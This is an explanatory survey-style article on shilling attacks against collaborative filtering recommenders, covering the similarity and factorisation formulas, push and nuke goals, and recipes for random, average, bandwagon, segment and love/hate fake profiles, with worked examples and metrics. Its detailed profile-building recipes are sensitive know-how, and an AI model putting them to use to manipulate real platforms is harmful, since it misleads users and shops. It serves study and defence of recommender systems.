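# Shilling attacks on collaborative filtering with random and popular-item profiles

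## How collaborative filtering works and where fake profiles enter

A shilling attack adds fake users to a recommender system's data to change what it recommends. Recommender systems choose which films, books, songs or products a website shows each visitor. Many use collaborative filtering, which recommends items to one person based on patterns in many other people's ratings, clicks or purchases. The technique needs only a record of who liked what, not descriptions of the items, and that record doesn't show whether a preference is genuine. An attacker can therefore add fifty false sets of preferences by opening fifty accounts, giving one product top marks from each and rating a few dozen other items as cover. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, called such accounts shills, after accomplices who pose as enthusiastic customers. Other papers use the terms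 "profile injection" or, more broadly, "data poisoning".

Collaborative filtering has been vulnerable to fake profiles almost since it began. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, described a system that predicted how much each reader would like articles on Usenet, a network of public discussion boards. Readers could rate under pseudonyms, and pseudonymous ratings were as useful to the system as signed ones. Resnick and colleagues argued that readers had an incentive to rate honestly, because false ratings would spoil their own predictions. That incentive works for readers who want predictions, but not for an attacker, who has no use for the recommendations that a fake account receives.

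Accounts are also cheap. Many sites ask a new user to enter a code from a text message, and a grey market sells ready-made verifications. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* put the average price over the year to July 2025 at 26 US cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and nearly five dollars in Japan. The worldwide average for Amazon was 12 cents. Quality varies. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. A verified account must also pass any later checks the site makes, so these prices are the minimum cost of an attack.

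### The user-item matrix

Collaborative filtering starts from the user-item matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The cell $r_{u,i}$ holds user $u$'s rating of item $i$. Most cells are empty. Lam and Riedl used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group runs. Their dataset has 999,799 ratings from 7,463 users on 3,404 films, which fill about 4% of the cells. Shops have even emptier tables. *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* (Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues, 2001) points out that even active customers of a large online bookshop may have bought well under 1% of its stock, since 1% of two million books is 20,000.

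A collaborative filtering system predicts the ratings that users haven't given. A site can show a user these predicted ratings, or it can show only the N items with the highest predictions, called a top-N list. Shops mostly show the list, and the difference matters a good deal when measuring attacks.

Explicit feedback is ratings that people enter on purpose, such as stars or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a system infers taste. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, listed purchases, browsing history, search patterns and mouse movements. Netflix uses both kinds. Its help pages name viewing history, members' ratings and the tastes of similar members as inputs, along with factors such as genre, language and time of day, so a fake profile there would affect only some of the inputs to a recommendation. Research on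 implicit feedback usually reduces the matrix to ones and zeros. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, use 1 if the user has interacted with the item and 0 if not. A fake profile in such a matrix is a list of items, and it cannot express dislike because a zero may only mean that the user never came across the item.

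### Three ways to predict a rating

User-based nearest neighbours, the method of GroupLens, relies on people who agreed with user $u$ in the past. It measures agreement between $u$ and another user $v$ by the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite tastes) to 1 (the same tastes):

$$w_{u,v}=\frac{\sum_{i}(r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i}(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

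The sums run over the items that both have rated, and $\bar r_u$ is $u$'s average rating. Subtracting the averages removes differences in generosity. If one reader uses only the scores 3 to 5 and another only 1 to 3, they can still correlate perfectly, and a 5 from the first then becomes a prediction of 3 for the second. The predicted rating is

$$\hat r_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v\in V}w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v\in V}|w_{u,v}|}$$

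The prediction is the user's own average rating plus a weighted average of how far above or below their own averages the neighbours rated the item, with more similar neighbours weighted more heavily. In Lam and Riedl's version, the neighbourhood $V$ contains the 20 users most similar to $u$ among those who have rated item $i$, excluding anyone whose similarity is below 0.1.

A fake profile enters this method as a neighbour. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) gives a toy example. Alice uses a book recommender, which would predict from the genuine user closest to her that she would rate a certain book 2 out of 5. Eve, the book's author, adds three fake profiles. One of them matches Alice better than any real user does, so the prediction becomes 5.

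With more neighbours, genuine ratings partly offset the fake ones. Suppose $u$ averages 3.5 stars and has two genuine neighbours, with similarities 0.8 and 0.5. The first rated the item 1 star below their own average, and the second rated it half a star below theirs. The prediction is $3.5+(0.8\times(-1)+0.5\times(-0.5))/1.3$, or about 2.7. Adding one fake neighbour with similarity 0.6, whose rating of the item is 1.4 stars above the fake profile's average, raises the prediction to about 3.4. A second, identical fake neighbour raises it to about 3.75.

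All of this requires the fake profile to correlate with $u$, so it must rate items that $u$ has also rated. A profile that rates only the promoted item has no similarity to anyone. A small overlap may not be enough either, because practical versions of the method shrink correlations based on few common items. Lam and Riedl's version did so when there were fewer than 50. This is why a fake profile also includes ratings of other items.

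Item-based nearest neighbours compares columns of the matrix instead of rows. Two items are similar if the same people tend to like both. Sarwar and colleagues measured this with the adjusted cosine:

$$s_{i,j}=\frac{\sum_{u}(r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_{u}(r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{u}(r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)^2}}$$

Here the sums run over the users who have rated both items. Each co-rating comes from a different person, and people use the scale differently, which is why the formula subtracts each user's own average and not the item's. The prediction is then a weighted average of what $u$ has said about the set $J$ of items most similar to $i$:

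$$\hat r_{u,i}=\frac{\sum_{j\in J}s_{i,j}\,r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j\in J}|s_{i,j}|}$$

The last formula averages only $u$'s own ratings. Fake profiles cannot add ratings to that average, but they can change the similarities, which determine which items are in $J$ and how much each counts. If the system ignores negative similarities, as Lam and Riedl's did, the prediction cannot exceed the highest rating that $u$ has given to an item in $J$. Eve can create profiles that rate both her own book and a favourite of Alice's crowd highly, to make the two books' columns of ratings more similar. Real users' ratings of both books also count towards the similarity and may lower it.

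Matrix factorisation does without neighbours. It describes each user by a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item by a list $q_i$ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers according to Koren and colleagues. These are the latent factors. For a film, one factor might turn out to track how serious the film is, another how much action it has; plenty of them correspond to nothing that anyone can name. The user's list gives the strength of the user's liking for each factor, and the predicted rating is the product of the two lists, entry by entry, added up:

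$$\hat r_{u,i}=q_i^{\top}p_u$$

Nobody sets the factors by hand. A training procedure picks the values that best reproduce the known ratings, by minimising

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}}\left(r_{u,i}-q_i^{\top}p_u\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2+\lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large factors, with strength $\lambda$, so that the model doesn't merely memorise its data. Most versions also add the overall average and a correction for each user and each item. In an example from Koren and colleagues, films average 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average and Joe rates films 0.3 below average, so the estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 before the factors are included.

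When the data are zeros and ones, the usual training goal is different. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, train their models to score an item the user has interacted with above one the user has not. Neural recommenders extend matrix factorisation, either by replacing the plain product with a neural network or by computing the factors from a graph that links users to their items.

Fake ratings enter a factor model as training data. Each one adds an error term to the sum, so the procedure must fit factors to the fake users as well as the real ones. This shifts the target's $q_i$, but the size and direction of the shift depend on the rest of the data, so the outcome is much harder to work out on paper than in the neighbour methods. Koren and colleagues briefly mentioned that a system might face adversarial users and showed how to give some ratings less weight in the sum, which helps only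 if the operator has some idea which ratings to doubt.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can do

The target item is the item whose recommendations the attacker wants to change. A push attack tries to get it recommended more often and a nuke attack less often. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates both from attacks that try to make all of a system's recommendations worse, typically to benefit a rival platform. The classic profiles are mostly used for push and nuke attacks.

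*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) divides the catalogue into four groups for each fake profile. The first is the target item. The second, which may be empty, contains selected items that the attacker picks deliberately, such as bestsellers. The third contains filler items, which make the profile resemble a real user's and, as the correlation formula shows, also connect it to real users. The fourth contains all the remaining items, which stay unrated. Hand-made attacks differ in how they choose the selected and filler items and what ratings they give them.

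Two numbers describe the scale of an attack. Attack size is the number of fake profiles as a percentage of the real ones. Lam and Riedl's 25 to 100 fake profiles among 7,463 users give attack sizes of 0.3% to 1.3%. Mobasher and colleagues instead counted fake profiles as a percentage of all profiles in the system. If that total includes the fakes, a "10%" attack on their 943 users means 105 fake profiles rather than 94, a difference too small to affect comparisons between papers. Filler size is the number of filler items in each profile, often given as a percentage of the catalogue. In the same data set, 5% of the 1,682 films is 84 films. An attacker using 94 profiles with 84 fillers each must enter about 7,900 ratings, not counting those for the target, in a data set that holds 100,000 real ones.

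Lam and Riedl allowed the attacker only to add new users and ratings by those users. They excluded password cracking, hacking, bribery and denial-of-service attacks, and later work on shilling has mostly kept the same limits. In the notation of *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025), the system ends up working from $\mathcal{D}'=\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_a$, the genuine data plus the attacker's. The attacker can add rows to the matrix but cannot delete an honest one-star rating, edit someone else's account or tamper with the software. Wang and colleagues also cover model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training updates that users' devices send to a shared model, but that requires a different kind of access.

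Papers vary much more in what they assume the attacker knows. Lam and Riedl's attacker cannot see the matrix but can find out broad statistics, such as each film's average rating, which many sites publish. In *IndirectAD* (2025), the attacker does not know which algorithm the site runs and has only part of the data, but enough to train a surrogate model. At the other extreme, some papers let the attacker read the model's parameters. Mobasher and colleagues considered both the effort of gaining knowledge and the effort of entering the profiles. They thought the second mattered even for an attacker with automated tools, because a site can limit how fast anyone builds up a profile.

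### Measuring the effect

The oldest of the common measures is prediction shift, the average change in the target item's predicted rating. With $\hat r_{u,i}$ for the prediction before the attack, $\hat r'_{u,i}$ for the prediction after it, and a set $U$ of real users,

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\left(\hat r'_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,i}\right)$$

Experiments usually average this again over a few dozen target items. This formula, from Mobasher and colleagues, gives a negative number for a successful nuke attack. Lam and Riedl counted movement towards the attacker's goal, so their successful nuke attacks have positive values.

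Hit ratio is the share of real users whose top-N list contains the target item. It depends heavily on N, since a top-50 list includes the whole top-10 list plus 40 more items, so hit ratios for different N are not comparable.

Prediction shift and hit ratio can disagree completely. Suppose the tenth film on every user's top-10 list has a predicted rating of 4.4. An attack that lifts its target from 2.0 to 3.5 for everybody produces a prediction shift of 1.5 stars, which is large on a five-star scale, but changes no top-10 list. An attack that lifts its target from 4.3 to 4.5 produces a shift of only 0.2, but puts the film on every list and raises the hit ratio from 0 to 1. Lam and Riedl likewise objected that earlier measures treated a move from 2 to 3 as equal to a move from 4 to 5. Mobasher and colleagues also noted that fake profiles rate other items and may lift the target's competitors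 along with it.

Lam and Riedl's remedy was expected top-N occupancy, the expected number of target items in a user's top N if the system breaks ties at random. Ties are common near the top of the scale when an algorithm predicts many ratings of five. In their example, items B, E and D take the first three of five places, and A, C and F tie for the last two. E and F are targets. E is certain of a place and counts as 1, while F has a two-thirds chance of a place and counts as two thirds, so the occupancy is about 1.67. They set N at 40 because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. With a single target and no ties, the average occupancy per user equals the hit ratio. With several targets it can exceed 1, and the same average can result from one target appearing in many users' lists or many targets appearing in a few users' lists.

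## How random, average, popular-item and segment profiles are built

Every classic recipe fills in the template of target, selected, filler and unrated items. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, wrote these as $i_t$, $I_S$, $I_F$ and $I_\varnothing$. With the notation of Yang (2015), in *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, for the rating rules, a fake profile is

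$$r(i)=\begin{cases} r_{max}\text{ (push) or }r_{min}\text{ (nuke)} & \text{if } i=i_t\\ \sigma(i) & \text{if } i\in I_S\\ \rho(i) & \text{if } i\in I_F\\ \text{no rating} & \text{if } i\in I_\varnothing\end{cases}$$

where $r_{max}$ and $r_{min}$ are the top and bottom of the scale. A recipe is a rule for choosing $I_S$ and $I_F$, together with the functions $\sigma$ and $\rho$. The selected items are usually the same in every profile of an attack, while the attacker draws new fillers for each profile so that the accounts don't look like copies of one another.

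A made-up shop has 1,000 customers and ten books. Book T is a new horror novel that its author wants to push, and E and F are established horror titles. The average of all ratings in the shop is 3.6. Each of the five right-hand columns is one fake profile with five ratings, and a dash means no rating.

| Book | Customers who rated it | Mean rating | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Segment | Average-over-popular |
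|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 3.9 | – | – | 5 | – | 4 |
| B | 450 | 3.3 | – | – | 5 | – | 3 |
| C | 200 | 3.9 | 3 | 4 | – | 1 | 4 |
| D | 120 | 2.8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | – | 3 |
| E (horror) | 90 | 4.1 | – | – | – | 5 | – |
| F (horror) | 60 | 3.8 | – | – | – | 5 | – |
| G | 40 | 3.1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| H | 25 | 2.2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | – |
| I | 15 | 4.4 | 3 | 4 | – | – | – |
| T (target) | 5 | 3.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

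### Random and average profiles

The random attack has no selected items. The attacker picks fillers at random from the whole catalogue and rates each with a draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the average of all ratings in the system:

$$I_S=\varnothing,\qquad \rho(i)\sim N(\bar r,\sigma^2)$$

Lam and Riedl used a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1 to match their MovieLens data. When ratings drawn this way are rounded to whole stars, about one-fifth are fives, one-third are fours and slightly under one-third are threes. The profile therefore has an ordinary-looking mix of stars, but its ratings don't match what customers think of each item. In the table, the random profile gives five stars to D, which customers generally dislike.

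A random profile is meant to look ordinary while requiring the attacker to know as little as possible. The attacker needs only the mean and spread of all ratings, which Lam and Riedl thought anyone could estimate by watching a few people use the site.

The number of ratings needed was much higher. Lam and Riedl had each fake user rate every film outside the target set because their algorithm reduced any correlation based on fewer than 50 common films. With 4% of the matrix filled, a profile of 100 random fillers has only about four films in common with an average user, and reaching 50 would take nearly 1,300 fillers. Their largest attack, with 100 fake users, added roughly 340,000 ratings to a data set of a million.

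The average attack chooses items in the same way and changes only the ratings, which now centre on each item's own mean:

$$I_S=\varnothing,\qquad \rho(i)\sim N(\bar r_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

Lam and Riedl used a standard deviation of 1.1 for every film, Yang used each item's own, and Williams also allowed the exact mean with no noise. The average profile relies on most people's tastes partly following the general opinion. A profile that rates C and I above D and H, as the shop's customers do on average, should agree slightly with many of them, whereas a random profile agrees with a customer only by chance.

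To build an average profile, the attacker needs the mean rating of each filler item, which could be thousands of means if the profile covers a whole catalogue. MovieLens published these means, and Lam and Riedl pointed out that the Internet Movie Database did too. The attacker can also use fewer fillers. Mobasher and colleagues reported that, against user-based neighbour methods, average ratings on a small subset of items worked as well as ratings on all of them. But an attacker who looks up fifty means and uses the same fifty items in every profile produces accounts that resemble each other.

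*Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) includes a more demanding version, the target-cluster attack, which replaces each item's overall mean rating with the mean among one group of users. The attacker must therefore know how that group rates each item, or guess from the type of item.

Later experiments use much shorter profiles than Lam and Riedl did. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) used 30 filler items by default for every attack. Williams considered extra ratings easier to add than extra accounts, because software can enter ratings but registration may require a person. He thought the main drawback of a long profile was that it is easier to detect, since no real customer has read every book in a shop.

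### Bandwagon profiles

A bandwagon profile gives the top rating to a few bestsellers and adds random fillers:

$$I_S=\text{widely popular items},\qquad \sigma(i)=r_{max},\qquad \rho(i)\sim N(\bar r,\sigma^2)$$

The bandwagon profile includes bestsellers to increase its overlap with real customers' ratings. In the shop above, the four fillers of the random profile have 360 ratings between them, so a customer has on average 0.36 books in common with it, not counting the target. The bandwagon profile also has four books besides the target, but two are the bestsellers A and B, and the average overlap is 1.2 books. Its fillers bring the fake user's average rating below five, so that the bestsellers count as books this user liked more than usual. Without the fillers, every rating would be a five, and there would be no differences from the average for a Pearson correlation to use.

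Mobasher and colleagues justified the choice of items by Zipf's law, under which the second most popular item gets about half as much attention as the first, the third about a third, and so on. If sales in a shop with 1,682 products followed the law exactly, the top ten products would account for 37% of them. Film ratings are less lopsided because each person rates a film only once, but they are still very uneven. In Lam and Riedl's data, the average film was rated by 294 users (4%), while the most-rated of their 22 target films was rated by 2,654 (36%). A film that popular gives a fake profile as much overlap with real users' profiles as nine average films.

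An attacker needs hardly any inside data to build popular-item profiles. Bestseller lists and box-office charts are public, and a title that sells well everywhere has probably sold well on the site under attack. Mobasher and colleagues therefore classed the attack as requiring little knowledge, and added that it could still succeed with only a small subset of the random filler items. Later experiments on user-based neighbour methods found its effect close to that of the average attack.

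*Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (2024) classes the bandwagon attack as white-box, meaning that it requires inside access, on the grounds that popularity is a fact about the training data. The disagreement partly reflects the difference between experiments and real attacks. An experimenter who picks the top ten items by counting ratings in the data set gives the attacker perfect popularity figures. A real attacker would work from public charts and get some of the ten wrong, but the attack would be only slightly less effective, since the eleventh most popular item is also in a great many profiles. The white-box label is easier to justify for a site with a niche public, or for a profile-building method that requires ranking several hundred items.

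The popular attack fills the profile with popular items and rates them at the bottom of the scale, giving 2 to those with above-average ratings and 1 to the others. Because these ratings follow the general opinion about which titles are better, the profile tends to correlate with real users. Its average rating is about 1.5, so in the user-based formula a rating of 5 from this profile counts as 3.5 stars above its average, compared with 1.4 stars for a long random or average profile. The attacker must know which popular titles people like better, and reading published reviews may be enough to learn this.

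### Segment profiles

A producer of horror films has little use for recommendations to people who hate horror. Williams added that misplaced recommendations may even do harm, because a reader of motorcycle manuals who keeps being offered children's fantasy may complain and give the attack away. The segment attack therefore aims at one group:

$$I_S=\text{items the group likes},\qquad \sigma(i)=r_{max},\qquad \rho(i)=r_{min}$$

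Williams defined the segment as all users who have rated every item in $I_S$ at or above some threshold. For the experiments in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues took five well-known horror films (*Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*) from public lists and defined the segment as everyone who had given at least three of them a 4 or 5. A segment profile needs selected items that are well liked within the segment, whereas a bandwagon profile needs items that many people have rated.

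Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack for item-based collaborative filtering, and the fillers get low ratings because of how that algorithm calculates similarity. The segment profile in the table has an average rating of 3.4. T and E are both 1.6 above it, so the profile adds $1.6\times1.6=2.56$ to the numerator of their adjusted cosine. C is 2.4 below the average, so the profile adds $1.6\times(-2.4)=-3.84$ to the numerator for T and C. A single profile therefore makes T more similar to the horror titles and less similar to the shop's other books. The average profile adds at most 0.56 to the numerator for T and any other book, and it favours whichever books are generally well liked. Mobasher and colleagues also considered random ratings for the fillers, but got their best results with the minimum rating.

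The attacker again needs little knowledge, just a list of a genre's favourites, and few ratings, because the selected items produce most of the effect. However, the attack reaches fewer people, because a reader who has never rated E or F has little to connect them to T.

### Average-over-popular profiles and recipes for demotion

Fillers drawn evenly from a whole catalogue are mostly obscure, and real people mostly rate things that are not. This makes an average profile look odd however sensible its ratings are. The average-over-popular attack, which Hurley and colleagues proposed in 2009 in work on detection, keeps the ratings of the average attack and draws the fillers, with equal probability, from the most popular $x$% of items only:

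$$I_S=\varnothing,\qquad I_F\subset\text{top }x\%,\qquad \rho(i)\sim N(\bar r_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

In the table $x$ is 50, so the fillers can only come from A to E. The four that the attacker drew give an average overlap of 1.37 books, the most of any profile in the table, although Yang describes the purpose of this restriction as disguise. The attacker needs a popularity ranking and the mean ratings of the items near its top. In a catalogue of 1,682 films with $x=20$, that is 336 films, too many to read off a list of current hits, but anyone willing to do the work could copy the figures from a public site. Each profile has as many ratings as in an average attack with equal filler size, and a detector can no longer identify these profiles just by looking for ratings of obscure titles.

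Random, average and average-over-popular profiles become nuke attacks, which demote the target, if the target gets a 1 instead of a 5. Two other profile types are used mainly for demotion. A love/hate profile gives the target the minimum rating and randomly chosen fillers the maximum, which requires no knowledge at all. The fake user's average is then close to 5, so a rating of 1 lies nearly four stars below it, compared with 2.6 stars in a long random profile. A reverse bandwagon profile gives the minimum to both the target and a set of selected items that people rate poorly, and its fillers are random. An attacker can find suitable items among well-known flops.

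### Attacks that assume too much knowledge

Two other attacks serve as benchmarks for the practical ones. In one, the sampling attack, the attacker copies whole profiles of real users and adds a high rating for the target item. The fake profiles have realistic rating patterns and lengths, and they correlate with users whose tastes resemble those of the copied user. Because the attack requires the site's private data, Mobasher and colleagues called it the least practical in terms of the knowledge it requires.

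The favourite-item attack works on one user at a time. The attacker gives the top rating to the target and to items that this user rated above their own average, and gives other items low or random ratings. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, gives a toy example in which adding five such profiles to a table of eight readers raises the similarity between the target and one reader's favourite book from −0.78 to 0.77. To do this across a site, the attacker would have to know what every user likes and build separate profiles for each. The segment attack requires less knowledge because the attacker only guesses what a group of users likes.

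Mobasher and colleagues treated the favourite-item attack as an upper bound on what other attacks based on users' tastes could achieve, and the sampling attack has a similar role for attacks that imitate the whole population. Neither is strictly an upper bound. Copying real users is the most realistic attack but not necessarily the most effective, and in Burke and colleagues' toy example a bandwagon attack did better.

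### From stars to clicks

Most of these methods mainly specify which ratings to assign, but much current research uses implicit feedback, which consists of ones and zeros instead of ratings. With such data, a profile is defined only by the items it includes. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) uses implicit feedback because it is so common in practice.

Several distinctions disappear when the data are clicks instead of ratings. The random and average profiles in the table become the same profile, {C, D, H, I, T}. The bandwagon profile becomes {A, B, D, H, T}, a mixture of popular and random items. Average-over-popular becomes {A, B, C, D, T}, which has only popular items and is close to what some papers call bandwagon. The segment profile changes most, because its ratings of 1 for C and H were meant to push those books away from T, and a click can only bring them closer. The attacker has to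 leave these fillers out or accept them as noise. Love/hate and reverse bandwagon have no direct equivalent, since both need a low rating for the target.

In *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024), each attack could produce ratings or clicks, as originally designed, while the recommenders under attack trained on binary data. In such a set-up, the segment attack's result depends on how ratings are converted to zeros and ones. If every rating counts as an interaction, the recommender treats a one-star rating on a filler item as a positive signal.

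When a site learns from browsing instead of ratings, it has no average item ratings for an attacker to look up, so the average attack takes no more work than the random attack and has no advantage over it. Entering the data may be harder, though. Burke and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can't call up a list of pages on such a site and assign scores to them. The attacker needs software that visits the site and moves through it in a planned way.

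### Where the names came from

In *Promoting Recommendations*, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) argued that researchers had compared the accuracy of collaborative filtering algorithms but neglected their robustness. They also described several ways to attack the algorithms. By 2004 the same group had formally analysed attacks in which fake profiles matched real ones except in their opinion of the target. The terms "push" and "nuke" come from this work. Lam and Riedl (2004) introduced the random and average attacks as RandomBot and AverageBot. In 2005 O'Mahony's group reported in *Recommender Systems* that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the ratings.

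The remaining names date mostly from 2005, and two of them changed within months. In January, Burke and colleagues used "segmented attack" for pushing one item while nuking its competitors, and admitted they had not found the best way to do it. Giving the competitors low ratings would fail against a user-based algorithm, because fans of the genre like those items and would no longer resemble the fake profiles. By August, Mobasher and colleagues, largely the same team, used "segmented attack" for the method described above and called the former "consistency attack" the favourite-item attack.

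The meaning of "bandwagon" has varied the most. Burke and colleagues used it for any profile tied to a fixed set of popular items and stressed that the ratings of those items need not be high. In their example, Alice dislikes one of the bestsellers, but most people have some opinion of it. They traced the idea to O'Mahony's group, which had used two well-liked items, and thought a real attack would need more because working systems require a minimum overlap. The August version fixed the rating at the maximum and made the fillers random. Yang lists two bandwagon attacks, one with fillers around the system mean and one with fillers around item means, and *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) allows either. *Stealthy Attack* describes bandwagon as selecting popular items and doesn't mention random ones. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*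 (2024) reports separate results for "popular" and "bandwagon". A profile with one bestseller among fifty random films and a profile of only bestsellers can therefore both be called "bandwagon", although their overlap with real users differs greatly.

Smaller differences in definition can also matter. *Advancing Recommender Systems* defines the random attack as giving every filler the mean of the whole database. Read literally, this gives all fillers the same rating, so a correlation cannot detect any preference among them. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) uses each item's most common rating in the average attack, and rates the fillers of the reverse bandwagon attack at 1 instead of around the system mean. It also measures attack size as a percentage of the target item's ratings, while most papers use a percentage of the number of users. For a film with 500 ratings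 on a site with 10,000 users, a "10%" attack is 50 fake profiles by the paper's definition and 1,000 by the usual one.

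## What theory says about fake profiles and nearest neighbours

In a user-based method, a fake profile affects a prediction only if the algorithm treats it as similar to the user. Random and popular-item profiles therefore differ in which users they affect, as a small example shows.

### Alice, Bob and three fake profiles

Suppose four films, A to D, have average ratings of about 4, 4, 3 and 3. Alice gives them 5, 4, 2 and 1, so her ratings follow the general opinion but are more extreme. Bob gives them 1, 2, 4 and 5. Both users' ratings average 3. To push a fifth film, which neither has rated, an attacker gives it a 5 in every fake profile. In the bandwagon profile, A and B are the popular films, and C and D are random fillers.

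| Fake profile | Ratings of A, B, C, D | Correlation with Alice | Correlation with Bob | Target's rating above the profile's own mean | Alice's prediction with one profile | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4, 3, 5, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Average | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 1.2 | 2.96 | 3.61 |
| Bandwagon | 5, 5, 4, 3 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.6 | 2.64 | 3.14 |

On the four shared films, Alice's ratings differ from her mean by 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the average profile's ratings differ from its mean by 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The correlation is

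$$w=\frac{2(0.5)+1(0.5)+(-1)(-0.5)+(-2)(-0.5)}{\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{1}}=\frac{3}{3.16}\approx0.95$$

The average profile is much blander than Alice's, but a correlation measures only whether two people's ratings rise and fall together. Bob's differences are Alice's with the signs reversed, so his correlation is −0.95. (These figures use each person's mean over the four shared films. Some systems use the mean of the whole profile, which for the average profile is 3.8 once the target is included, and the similarity to Alice then falls to 0.81.)

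Before the attack, Alice has one real neighbour, with similarity 0.8, who rated the target 1.5 stars below their own mean. Her predicted rating is $3-1.5=1.5$. The average profile rates the target 1.2 above its mean of 3.8, and adding it gives

$$3+\frac{0.8(-1.5)+0.95(1.2)}{0.8+0.95}\approx2.96$$

Three such profiles raise the prediction to 3.61. Each additional profile has less effect, and the prediction can never exceed 4.2, which is Alice's mean plus 1.2. The bandwagon profile resembles Alice just as closely but moves her prediction less, because its fives for the bestsellers raise its own mean to 4.4, so a 5 for the target is only 0.6 above that mean. This difference shrinks in a longer profile, where random fillers bring the mean back towards the middle of the scale.

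The average and bandwagon profiles influence Alice's prediction because she likes what most people like. Bob has opposite tastes, so his similarity to these profiles is negative. If the algorithm ignores negative similarities, as Lam and Riedl's did, his prediction doesn't change. If it keeps them, the attack can backfire. For example, if Bob has one real neighbour, with similarity 0.8, who rated the target exactly at their own mean, one average profile lowers his prediction from 3 to about 2.35, because the formula counts a high rating from someone with opposite tastes against the item. Lam and Riedl thought attackers might exploit negative correlations for very strong attacks, but expected operators to disable them because they led to poor recommendations.

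The bandwagon result depends on which films are the bestsellers. Alice likes A and B, so a profile that gives both a 5 correlates positively with hers as long as it rates C and D below 5. If C and D had been the bestsellers, the profile would have matched Bob instead. A real attacker picks titles that most people like, so the profile matches most people who have rated them, but not those who disliked them.

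The random profile's correlation of exactly 0 is due to chance, and another draw, such as 5, 3, 4, 2, correlates 0.71 with Alice. If a fake profile's ratings are independent of a user's, their correlation over $m$ shared items averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$. That is 0.58 for four items but only 0.09 for 134, the average number of films rated per user in Lam and Riedl's data. With 134 shared items, about one random profile in eight would exceed their minimum similarity of 0.1 by chance. An attacker with 100 random profiles would therefore have about a dozen candidate neighbours for such a user, all with low weights. Random profiles are weak but not useless, because the algorithm selects the ones that happen to fit.

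A fake profile with moderate similarity to a user may be enough to displace genuine neighbours. Neither bland profiles nor real neighbours correlate with a user at 0.95 over fifty films. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2002), in *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, reported few exceptionally high correlations between users who shared more than 20 films, even among about 80,000 MovieLens users.

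### Significance weighting

The example has an obvious weakness, which is that four films are very little evidence of shared taste. Herlocker and colleagues had noticed the problem in ordinary use. Users often had near-perfect neighbours with whom they shared only three to five items, and these neighbours "frequently proved to be terrible predictors". Their remedy, significance weighting, shrinks a similarity in proportion to how far the number of shared items $m$ falls short of a cutoff, usually 50:

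$$w'_{u,v}=w_{u,v}\times\frac{\min(m,50)}{50}$$

They tested the idea for accuracy, not security, on 100,000 ratings from 943 users. A cutoff of 10 unexpectedly made predictions worse, cutoffs of 25 or more improved them, and raising the cutoff beyond 50 added little.

Significance weighting cuts the average profile's similarity to Alice from 0.95 to 0.076, because the two share only four films. With a minimum similarity of 0.1, the algorithm discards the profile. Without a minimum, the fake profile raises Alice's prediction from 1.5 to only 1.73, provided the real neighbour shares at least 50 films with her and so keeps a weight of 0.8. *Impact of Relevance Measures on the Robustness and Accuracy of Collaborative Filtering* (Sandvig, Mobasher and Burke, 2007) found that significance weighting improved both accuracy and robustness to fake profiles.

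An attacker can respond by sharing more items with each user. To pass a minimum of 0.1, a profile with an unweighted similarity of $w$ needs at least $5/w$ items in common with the user, or 17 when $w$ is 0.3. In a catalogue as sparsely rated as Lam and Riedl's, a profile would need about 430 evenly drawn fillers to share 17 with an average user. Lam and Riedl made their profiles so long because shorter ones had already failed against this kind of algorithm. About 50 popular fillers would be enough if one user in three had rated each of them.

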